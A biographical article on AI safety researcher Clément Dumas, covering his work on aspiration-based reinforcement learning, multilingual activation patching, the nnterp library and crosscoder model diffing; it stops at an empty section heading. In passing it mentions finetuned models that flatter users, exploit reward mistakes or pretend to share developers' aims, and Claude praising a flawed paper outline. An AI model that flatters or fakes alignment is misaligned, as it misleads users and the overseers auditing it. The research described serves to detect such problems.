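# Clément Dumas: research career and main papers in language model interpretability

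## From ENS Paris-Saclay to EPFL and MATS

Clément Dumas is a French AI safety researcher who studies what happens inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Dumas trained in computer science at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) Paris-Saclay and worked on multilingual models at EPFL, the Swiss federal university in Lausanne. Since joining the MATS research program, Dumas has mostly studied what changes inside an existing model when someone trains it further.

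Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through a series of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. Nobody chooses in advance what these numbers represent, because the model develops its representations during training. Much interpretability work therefore consists of finding which directions in the space of these vectors correspond to which concepts.

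A new language model first learns to continue all sorts of text, such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations. The result is usually called a base model, the term Anthropic's *The persona selection model* uses. Developers then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A chat model is a base model that has been finetuned to answer users. Without that finetuning, a model given a question may well continue with more questions, because some texts are lists of questions.

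Model diffing is the study of how a model's internals change during finetuning. The forum tag page *Model Diffing* traces the phrase to a post about the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and credits Anthropic's team with popularizing it. The analogy is with software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed since the last version. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) starts with an update OpenAI released that made its model excessively flattering, and asks whether examining the internal changes could have caught the problem. The paper assumes that there should be less to understand in finetuning because it takes far less computing power than the original training and makes more targeted changes. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Dumas coauthored, still calls it a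 hypothesis that finetuning mostly reweights behaviors the model already had.

### Studies and first projects

Dumas spent 2020 to 2022 in the *classes préparatoires*, intensive two-year courses (12 hours of mathematics a week) that prepare French students for the entrance exams of selective schools. Dumas then took a double bachelor's degree in computer science at ENS Paris-Saclay in 2022-23, followed by a year in the research master's MPRI. These studies are listed on the CV Dumas put online in early 2024; a later version adds a second master's, the MVA (mathematics, vision, learning), for 2024-25. The hobby projects on the early CV are search problems unrelated to AI safety: genetic algorithms and tree search for the travelling salesman problem, and bots for six programming games.

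Dumas's CV first lists activities in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, in autumn 2022. In October Dumas joined a hackathon run by EffiSciences, a French organization, about models given data unlike their training data. In November Dumas took part in ML4G, a one-week alignment camp also run by EffiSciences, and an interpretability hackathon featuring Neel Nanda, who became Dumas's mentor two years later. At another hackathon in December, Dumas's team came fourth with a project on trojans (hidden malicious behaviors) in transformers, the standard architecture of language models. Dumas also attended the Turing seminar, an alignment reading group at ENS, during that academic year.

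Dumas's first proper research project was *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a two-month internship with Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where Heitzig leads a group on game theory. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, and the standard agent looks for the behavior that earns the highest expected total. Many people in AI safety distrust this approach because the reward is usually a rough stand-in for what the designer wanted, and the harder an agent tries to maximize it, the more its errors matter.

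So the project tried agents that do not maximize. The write-up, *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, borrows from satisficing, the idea of settling for an option that is good enough. The agent receives a target, ℵ, and tries to make its expected return equal to ℵ. Suppose one lever yields 2 apples on average and another yields 10. A maximizer always pulls the second lever, but an agent with a target of 4 can pull it a quarter of the time and the first lever otherwise, because 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.

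Longer tasks are harder, and the reason is visible in the algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves that estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ discounts the future, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The "max" assumes that the agent will maximize from then on. An aspiring agent won't, so its estimates of the future depend on what it will be aiming for later, and the algorithm has to track that as well. Dumas derived new versions of Q-learning and of its neural-network variant, DQN. They looked promising on multi-armed bandits, which are problems of the lever kind, and fell short in more complex settings. The post is frank about this, and about being Dumas's first project in reinforcement learning.

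In *All of Clément Dumas's Comments + Replies*, Dumas told a reader, Nathan Helm-Burger, that the agent "does not care about the probability of getting exactly X apples", only about the average over many trials. Helm-Burger had taken it to be maximizing its chance of harvesting X apples. An agent that maximizes the probability of hitting a target is again a maximizer, and has reason to keep recounting its apples. When the target is an average, though, a single run can fall far from it. An agent with a target of 4 could harvest nothing three times and 16 apples the fourth time, and still average exactly 4.

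### Looking inside: value estimates and XORs

From October 2023, Dumas worked with Walter Laurito of Cadenza Lab in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which puts newcomers on projects with a supervisor. He was still working on reinforcement learning agents, but now studied what they represent internally. The team started from Contrast-Consistent Search, a method developed for language models. It looks for a direction in the activations that tracks truth, using no labeled answers, only the constraint that if a statement scores as likely true, its negation should score as likely false.

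In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues adapted this to game-playing agents. They looked for a direction that tracks the "value" of the current state, meaning how well the agent is doing. They had some success in the late layers of the critic network with certain training objectives. This is where one would most expect to find it, since developers train the critic to estimate value. In the middle layers, Dumas explained in a reply to a reader, features such as which side the ball was on were very salient. Without labels, the search cannot distinguish the feature its user wants from other consistent features.

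Dumas also posted notes by a co-author, Robert Klassert, on extending the method to single-player games. The plan was to run the trained agent alongside deliberately noisy copies and require the estimated value to be higher for the real agent than for the copies. This condition needs no labels, but other terms in the proposed objective used the true reward, and the commenter Charlie Steiner objected that this felt like "cheating". I find it hard to disagree, because a probe that learns from the real reward may predict the reward whether or not the agent holds any such estimate.

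In January 2024 Dumas moved to language models and took up a puzzle raised by Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Marks's hypothesis, called RAX, was that language models represent the XORs of arbitrary pairs of features as separate directions, even for pairs that nobody would ever need to combine. If so, probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train to read a concept off the activations, could fail on new data. Suppose every sentence in a probe's training data lacks some feature B. On that data "true" and "true XOR B" are identical, and a probe that has learned the second will give reversed answers on sentences that have B.

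A probe can score well on XOR even if the model has no XOR direction. OR and XOR agree in three of the four possible cases (they differ only when both features are present), so a probe that has found only OR is right about 75% of the time. Dumas made this point in a forum discussion and reported that in Pythia-70m, a small open model with published snapshots from throughout its training, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at training step 16,000. For a model of that size, this is weak support for the hypothesis.

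### EPFL, MATS and the work with Julian Minder

Dumas then interned at EPFL's data science lab in 2024, under Chris Wendler and Robert West. Wendler and West had already studied whether Llama models work internally in English, and Dumas worked on the follow-up, a study of how models translate words. A workshop at the ICML machine learning conference chose it as a spotlight that summer. In June 2025, Dumas announced that ACL, a major meeting in language processing, had accepted an extended version for its main conference.

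By October 2024 Dumas was in the training phase of Nanda's stream at MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. The research phase, MATS 7.0, ran for ten weeks from January to March 2025, with about 80 fellows and 40 mentors. MATS had deliberately reduced interpretability's share of that cohort to make room for evaluations and for work on oversight and control. Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, described a similar shift at DeepMind, where their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favor of problems on which they could measure progress. Model diffing fits this approach fairly well, because researchers who did the finetuning themselves know what they trained into the model and can check whether a method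 finds it.

Julian Minder, a fellow in the same cohort, became Dumas's main collaborator. They wrote two papers with Nanda and others. In the first, they studied what chat training adds to a model and examined a comparison tool called the crosscoder. In the second, they showed that narrow finetuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. In posts from autumn 2025, Dumas said that Minder led the second paper and built its automated agent, which works out what a model's finetuning was about.

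An extension followed the ten weeks, and during it Dumas, Minder and Nanda published their June 2025 post on model diffing. It is unclear how long the extension lasted. A June 2026 copy of Dumas's forum profile still describes the work with Nanda and Minder as part of the MATS 7 extension. The August 2026 version of *Diff Mining* lists Dumas's affiliations as ENS Paris-Saclay and MATS, and Minder's as EPFL and MATS. Those are the latest dated affiliations, and neither the profile nor the paper mentions a new job or a doctorate.

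### Personas, constitutions and Claude as a colleague

Dumas's forum comments from 2026 cover a wider range of topics than the papers, and several concern personas. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, a chatbot's underlying network simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. A popular cartoon draws the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. In *Clément Dumas's Shortform*, Dumas likes a variation in which the mask also has some influence over the monster. The simulator powers the assistant, but the assistant "also has some power over it". As possible evidence, Dumas points to an Anthropic experiment in which, on one interpretation, Claude's persona pushed a text toward the outcome it preferred even outside the Assistant's own turn.

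The other example is a story written by a base model, in which a character produces a magic book, declares that whatever it contains will shape the rest of the tale, and writes in it. The story then follows what the character wrote, because those words are now part of the text that the model is continuing. The main difference, as Dumas notes, is that this persona arose in the context, whereas reinforcement learning produced Claude's. This difference is large because the magic book's influence is visible in the text, while a trained persona would have to exert its influence through the model's weights, and the story is no evidence that this happens.

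Dumas discussed constitutions, the written principles that developers train a model to follow, in a reply to *A List of Research Directions in Character Training*, a post from the research group Aether. The post proposes to test whether a model that reflects on its principles would want to swap them for others, and whether repeated revisions would ever settle. Dumas suggested letting the model edit its constitution during training and looking at the edits. Dumas thought this would be most relevant where the training uses AI feedback, meaning that a model grades the answers. If the grader works from the edited text, each edit shapes the model that makes the next one. Dumas was also keen on the post's proposal for automated audits of how well models keep to their constitutions.

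Dumas evidently uses Claude a lot as a research assistant. A shortform comment on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates to February 2026, addresses people who feel guilty about not using up their subscription. Dumas writes that the model can work alone for hours on a vague research task and return a report that is "almost good", but that it takes time to get it started, review its work, ask for changes and review those. Everything it produced had some value, but it didn't habitually step back and attack its own work, so Dumas did not think it worth running around the clock. In another comment on the profile, the writer similarly describes struggling to get good enough results on open-ended tasks, though the output was enough to scale up and write up by hand.

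Dumas had earlier complained about flattery from Claude. Dumas asked it about the outline of a section in a technical paper, with and without a prompt telling it not to be sycophantic, and called the difference dramatic. Without the prompt, Claude approved the outline and expanded it, while with the prompt it pointed out what was missing.

One odd comment on Dumas's profile is about calming Claude down. Dumas probably wrote it, but the profile also includes passages quoted from other people, so the attribution isn't certain. The writer wanted a very complex web page, and Claude kept building a simpler, useless one. After three attempts the writer proposed a break, and the two did some "breathing" turns and played a text improv game (Dumas does improv theater). Claude then built the site in one go, directing six other agents. The comment mentions Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026 according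 to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), so it dates from that spring. The writer advises pointing out a model's known quirks kindly, because venting frustration works less well. That may be right, but before the successful attempt the writer and Claude had also compressed the early part of the conversation, which contained the failed attempts. Claude may have been less inclined to repeat them because they were no longer in front of it.

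## How models translate words: the EPFL study and the nnterp software

The EPFL work began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta trained mostly on English (89.7% of the text). They gave the models small translation exercises, such as four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, "fleur" (flower), to translate. The models correctly answered 花, but partway through the computation the most likely next word appeared to be the English "flower", which occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer.

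This reading came from the logit lens, a technique that a writer called nostalgebraist posted on the forum LessWrong in 2020. Normally a model picks its next token using only the last layer. It multiplies the activation h by a matrix U that has one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token t a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t) ∝ exp(U_t · h).

Activations have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can do the same multiplication with an activation from the middle of the model and see which tokens score highest. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the first 40 layers gave no sensible tokens. English tokens scored higher than Chinese ones from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese tokens scored higher only in the last ten layers.

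Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers hold concepts rather than words, and that the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to 花 because the model saw so much English in training. The logit lens would also give "flower" if the model translated French into English and then English into Chinese, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also doesn't show anything in the activation that has no bearing on the next token, which seems to be a lot. Until about layer 70, the activations overlapped with the token directions only about a fifth as much as a typical token's own vector does.

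More fundamentally, this kind of reading does not show what causes the model's answer. The researcher, not the model, multiplies the middle-layer activation by U. The answer depends on the later layers, which may not use the part of the activation that resembles "flower". To test whether they do, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

### Putting a book where the lemon was

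*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studies how models translate words using activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Dumas and Wendler are listed as equal contributors. The first version, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues), was a 2024 ICML workshop paper, though it is sometimes misdated to 2025.

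The experiment uses two prompts. The source prompt asks for the German word for book to be translated into Italian, so the right answer is "libro". The target prompt asks for the French word for lemon to be translated into Chinese, so the right answer is 柠檬. Each prompt contains five worked examples and stops at the opening quotation mark of the answer. The researchers run the source prompt and save the activation of that quotation mark at one layer. They then run the target prompt, overwrite the activation of its final quotation mark at the same layer with the saved one, and let the run finish. They repeat this for each layer.

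With two concepts and two languages there are four possible answers, and the one the model gives shows what the copied activation contained. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, over 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layer where the activation goes in | Model's answer | Concept from | Output language from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | target | target |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" (lemon, Italian) | target | source |
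| about 16–31 | "libro" (book, Italian) | source | source |

In the middle row, the model outputs "limone", which is the correct answer to neither prompt. At those layers, the copied activation already encodes Italian as the output language but not yet the concept "book". The remaining layers of the target run then take the concept "lemon" from the French word and express it in Italian. So the model determines the output language a few layers before the concept.

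To test what the quotation mark's activation does in layers 0–11, Dumas and colleagues used source prompts that kept the format but filled it with random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Patching in activations from these prompts at layers 0–11 did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy began to drop from layer 4 when the source prompt had no worked examples, and fell almost to zero when its characters were shuffled. They suggest that the early activation mainly marks where the answer goes.

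The earlier study by Wendler and colleagues scored answers against a single GPT-4 translation for each word. Dumas and colleagues instead accepted all the suitable translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary database, so "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count as French for "shop". They added up the probabilities of the accepted translations' first tokens and discarded pairs of prompts where two of the possible answers began with the same token.

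### Averaging a concept over languages

Two explanations fit the table. Under the first, H1, the model represents concept and language independently. It works out the output language, identifies the concept BOOK, and expresses that concept in that language. Under the second, H2, a concept is always entangled with its language. The model represents German-book and French-book separately, with no shared BOOK, and needs a separate circuit for each language pair and direction. For ten languages, H2 would require 90 translation circuits, while H1 would require ten ways of putting a concept into words.

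To distinguish between the two hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, overwriting its activations from a chosen layer through to the end of the model. With a single source prompt, the model produced 书, the Chinese word for book, when the patch started anywhere in layers 0–15. Starting later did not work because the model had already copied the concept from the word to the final quotation mark. Both hypotheses predict this result, so it does not show which is correct, although a different result would have ruled out both.

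Next they took five source prompts for the same concept, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched in the average of the five activations. Suppose H1 is true and each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, z_i = z_C + z_ℓi. The average of k such activations is then

(1/k) Σ z_i = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓi.

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged because it is the same in every term. It mixes the language parts, but this should do little harm because the target prompt already determines that the answer must be in Chinese. Under H2, the activations don't separate into concept and language parts, so a point midway between those for "Buch" and its Russian equivalent need not mean anything, and the probability of the right answer should fall.

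Averaging across several languages improved the model's translations. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different worked examples did not, so the gain came from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, because a word in one language may lead the model to a slightly wrong concept, which the other languages correct.

I think this is strong evidence against H2 as stated, but that version is quite extreme. If German-book and Russian-book shared most of their representation and differed in some small way specific to books, concept and language would strictly be entangled, yet averaging would still help. According to the paper, they may still be "entangled in more subtle ways". Another complication is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer in the main experiment, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt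 that contained the Chinese word.

A second experiment, in which the model had to write definitions instead of translations, avoids that overlap for some languages. The prompt lists words with their definitions ("apple" is followed by "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin"), and the researchers replaced the activations of the last word with an average over other languages. For definitions in English, none of the source words was English. The model's definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the word itself, or better, and averaging over several languages worked slightly better than using one. Results were similar whether the averaged activations came from translation prompts or definition prompts, which suggests that the representation is not specific to translation.

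A definition counts as "good" here if a separate model that scores similarity of meaning rates it as close to BabelNet's definitions. This rough measure can show that the definition describes the right object, but not that every detail is correct.

The averaging result also held in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. The order in the table holds less well in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. Their "limone" phase is weaker, so they probably compute language and concept at overlapping layers.

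### How far the result goes

The study used very easy concepts that every language has a word for. They come from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary, and the first patching experiment used 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts from that list. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as the kind of concept they did not test. If a concept exists mainly in one language, it is unclear what averaging it over languages would mean.

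Nouns may be a favorable case in another way too. In an example from *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), a model writes a French sentence, and the logit lens shows English first for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake and sun), but not for the other parts of speech. Findings about nouns such as "book" and "lemon" therefore may not hold for prepositions.

The most direct comparison is with a study of factual recall, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, in which Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) also patched the last token between languages. For example, when they copied a middle-layer activation from the English prompt "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is), two of their three models often answered with the capital, in Spanish. The activation already encoded what was being asked,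 which they call the relation, but not yet the output language. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found in translation.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. Every prompt in the translation study asks for a translation, so the relation never varies and the output language is the main part of the task left to specify. The concept corresponds more closely to the factual study's answer than to its relation, and in the factual study too, the language arrives before the model extracts the answer. Fierro and colleagues interpret the last token as a "function vector", an activation that encodes which operation to perform on the subject. On this view, both studies found that the model determines the operation before carrying it out. However, the studies used different models. XGLM and EuroLLM, the two models in which the relation arrived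 before the language, have a more balanced mix of training languages than Llama 2. In the third model, mT5, relation and language arrived at about the same time.

Fierro and colleagues also found that a task activation formed in English worked on a subject in another language, so representations of subjects and relations seem to be largely shared across languages. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) likewise reports interventions on factual recall whose results fit a shared concept space centered on English.

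A shared space does not have to center on English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) analyzed Aya 23 with the logit lens and at the level of individual neurons, and found that the model activates representations of related languages during translation instead of a single pivot language. Averaging a concept's representations over languages also improved translation in Aya 23. Together, these results suggest that English appears in Llama 2's middle layers more because of its training data than because models generally need a pivot language.

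A model can also share concepts across languages without sharing factual knowledge across them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) points out that models often answer a factual question correctly in one language and fail in another. For example, a model can have a common representation of a country and still fail to retrieve its capital when asked in some languages.

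The debate was still open in November 2025, when *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* called earlier findings conflicting, with some pointing to English-biased processing and others to shared grammatical structures. The paper also describes all existing approaches as relying mainly on static probing. That description fits the logit lens better than activation patching, which intervenes in the computation layer by layer.

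### nnterp: one set of names for every model

Patching experiments need software that can pause a model partway through its computation, read an activation and replace it. Dumas and colleagues used NNsight for all of their patching experiments. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to write such interventions as ordinary Python. In one example, three lines of code activate three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, changing the model's output from "truth" to "lie".

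NNsight works on the original model code from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, where each model family has its own naming scheme. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama, so an experiment written for one breaks on the other. TransformerLens, an older library by Nanda and Joseph Bloom, avoids this problem by reimplementing each model under common names. However, somebody has to reimplement every new architecture by hand, and the copy can differ numerically from the original.

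*nnterp*, a single-author paper by Dumas from November 2025, describes a third approach. The library keeps the model's original code and only renames its modules, using a feature NNsight already had. For GPT-2 it maps `h` to `layers` and `attn` to `self_attn`; for Llama it mostly just moves `layers` up a level. `model.layers_output[5]` then returns the output of the same-numbered layer in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, and the old names still work. These simple renaming rules let researchers check whether a finding holds on a second or third model.

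The format of layer outputs also varies. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers began to return a plain tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing it. Code that took the first element of the output used to get the activations of all the texts in a batch, but after the change it might get only those of the first text, with no error message. Dumas writes that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The nnterp accessors return the tensor in either case.

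Whenever someone loads a model, the library also tests that outputs have the expected shapes, that interventions affect the output, and that attention probabilities (the weights a token places on earlier tokens) add up to 1. According to Dumas, these tests caught the 4.54 problem on the first day. The library also has built-in support for the logit lens, steering, and Patchscope, a patching method that makes a model put its own activations into words.

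Dumas calls the tests sanity checks rather than guarantees of correctness. The attention probabilities are the most fragile part, because nnterp finds them through the names of variables inside Hugging Face's code, and a new release can change those names. Reading the probabilities also requires a slower implementation of attention. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that even when the test passes, the model may transform the probabilities further before using them.

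The abstract of the nnterp paper lists support for "50+ model variants" from 16 architecture families, but a later section gives 21 families and refers to an appendix that lists 26 model classes. Grouping those classes by name gives about 17 families, so the totals probably depend on choices such as whether to count Qwen 2 and Qwen 3 separately. The front page of the documentation gives no number. More helpfully for users, it says that some Hugging Face models will not work, and that a model that loads without failing the tests is probably fine even if nobody has tried its architecture before.

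By January 2026, the nnterp repository belonged to the team that maintains NNsight, according to ecosyste.ms' *nnterp*. The nnterp documentation now includes an option to run experiments on that team's remote machines, which the paper had listed as future work. The page for version 1.3.0, *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, still lists two areas where help is wanted: gradients, and access to the query, key and value vectors from which a model computes attention. Researchers who need these still have to use NNsight directly.

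## What chat training adds to a model: the crosscoder study

At MATS, Dumas and Minder compared a base model with its chat version, whereas in the translation study Dumas examined the internals of one model at a time.

In their June 2025 post, Dumas and colleagues planned to study what finetuning changes in a model without first having to understand the base model. They expected finetuning to be easier to understand than the original training, and argued that many worrying behaviors emerge during it, including flattery, exploiting mistakes in the reward, and pretending to share the developers' aims. They added that base models probably do some of these things too, and that finetuning may mostly change how often they happen and what triggers them. A researcher who could see that change inside the model might still catch the problem before release.

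### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers. A language model seems to handle far more than 2,304 concepts, so it can't use a separate number for each one. The usual hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. These directions overlap, but this causes little confusion because only a few concepts are present at each token.

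A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering those directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers f_1, f_2 and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the list:

h ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j + b.

Each entry j is called a latent. The vector d_j is its direction, which stays fixed after training, and f_j is how strongly the latent is active at this token. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation while keeping the number of active latents small. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. After training, they read the texts on which a latent is active and try to guess what it stands for.

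At Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to several layers or several models at once. To compare two models, they run the same text through both and give both activations to one encoder, which produces a single list of f_j. The crosscoder then rebuilds each activation with a separate set of directions:

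h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b^base

h_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

If only the chat model has a certain concept, the corresponding latent is useless for rebuilding the base model's activation, and training should shrink d_j^base to nothing. So researchers can compare the lengths (norms) of the two vectors:

Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)).

This score is 0.5 when the vectors are equally long and 1 when the base vector is zero. Dumas and Minder classed latents as "chat-only" if they scored at least 0.9, meaning the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector.

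Lindsey and colleagues called their results on model diffing very preliminary and could not make sense of many of the latents they found. In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that latents exclusive to one model tended to be active very often and to mix several meanings.

### How a shared concept can look new

If a concept is missing from the base model, its base vector should be zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, asked whether the converse is true. The original crosscoder keeps latents sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds this term to the training loss:

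μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖).

The penalty can shrink a base vector to zero even though the concept is present in the base model, a fault they call Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. Let f and μ both be 1, and measure the error as a squared distance. A base vector of length 0.4 would reconstruct the base model's share exactly, but it would add 0.4 to the penalty and reduce the error by only 0.4² = 0.16. A length of 0.1 would add 0.1 to the penalty and reduce the error by 0.07. The sum of penalty and error is lowest at length zero. In the chat model, the same trade-off only shortens the vector from 3 to 2.5, so the latent looks chat-only.

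The other fault, Latent Decoupling, splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1, and the concept is active at strength 3. The L1 penalty for a shared latent is then 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together have the same total penalty, 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent over the pair, and the chat-only latent in the pair looks like something that finetuning created.

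Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in their L1 crosscoder in which a base-only latent and a chat-only latent pointed in almost the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, so they were not plain duplicates. In those cases, the models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different places.

### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

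To find the false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a latent's chat vector d is present in the base model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, looks for the multiple of the latent that fits those activations best over many tokens i:

β_base = argmin_β Σ_i ‖β f_i d − h_i^base‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Expanding the square gives β² ‖d‖² Σ f_i² − 2β Σ f_i (d · h_i^base), plus a term that doesn't depend on β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

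β_base = Σ_i f_i (d · h_i^base) / (‖d‖² Σ_i f_i²).

If d has length 1 and the latent is always either off (0) or on (1), β is the average amount of d in the activations where the latent is on. The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β_chat, and the ratio is

ν = β_base / β_chat.

Suppose the chat model has 10 units of d wherever the latent is on, while the base model has 10 units in 30% of those places and none in the rest. Then β_chat is 10, β_base is 3 and ν is 0.3. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The ratio is more useful than β_base alone because directions overlap, so even a chat-specific latent will correlate a little with something in the base model.

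The same calculation can also distinguish the two faults. In Complete Shrinkage, the concept remains in the error, the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In Latent Decoupling, it is in the reconstructed part, because another latent has supplied it. Minder and colleagues therefore computed a ratio for each part and called a latent chat-specific only if both ratios were low (below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part).

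To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a method from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). During training, BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest latents across a batch of n activations and sets the rest to zero. One activation may use a single latent and another more than 80, as long as the average is k.

BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a vector. In the first example above, the best length for the base vector is therefore 0.4, and the concept no longer disappears from the base model. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept into a base-only and a chat-only latent, because when both are active they take up two of the available places, while a shared latent would need only one.

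### What the crosscoders found

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using web text and chat conversations. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. They repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and on two models with narrower finetuning. In the table, "false" means ν was above 0.6.

| Finetuned model | L1: finetuned-only latents | False | BatchTopK: finetuned-only latents | False |
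| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | none found |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | none found |

The improvement is clear for chat training. In the last two rows, the BatchTopK crosscoder made no false discoveries only because it made no discoveries at all. Latent Scaling, used instead of the length test, found 13 medical latents with ν below 0.2 in the BatchTopK crosscoder and seven in the L1 crosscoder, but none for reasoning in either.

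None of this shows that the latents affect what the model writes. Dumas implemented most of the experiments that test this, while Minder did most of those on Latent Scaling. The two are equal first authors, in random order, and they developed the ideas together. The test relies on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)).

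Here t runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as P puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under Q.

Minder and colleagues took 512 conversations and ran the base model on them up to layer 13. They put its activations into the chat model, a form of activation patching, and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's usual ones. They then changed the base activations using the crosscoder's latents and measured how much this reduced the divergence.

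With all the latents, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each response. Those early tokens matter because the gap there was more than three times as large as over the full response. The first few words also often determine whether the model answers or refuses.

Over full responses, swapping in the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in the rebuilt part. So both dictionaries miss a good deal of what makes a chat model behave like one. Over the early tokens, the part they failed to rebuild did less than half as well.

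Next, they checked whether the length test identifies the latents that matter. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest scores in each crosscoder and tested the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the early-token gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. So the L1 crosscoder did contain useful latents, but the length test was not a good way to find them.

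### Refusals, false facts and the edges of a conversation

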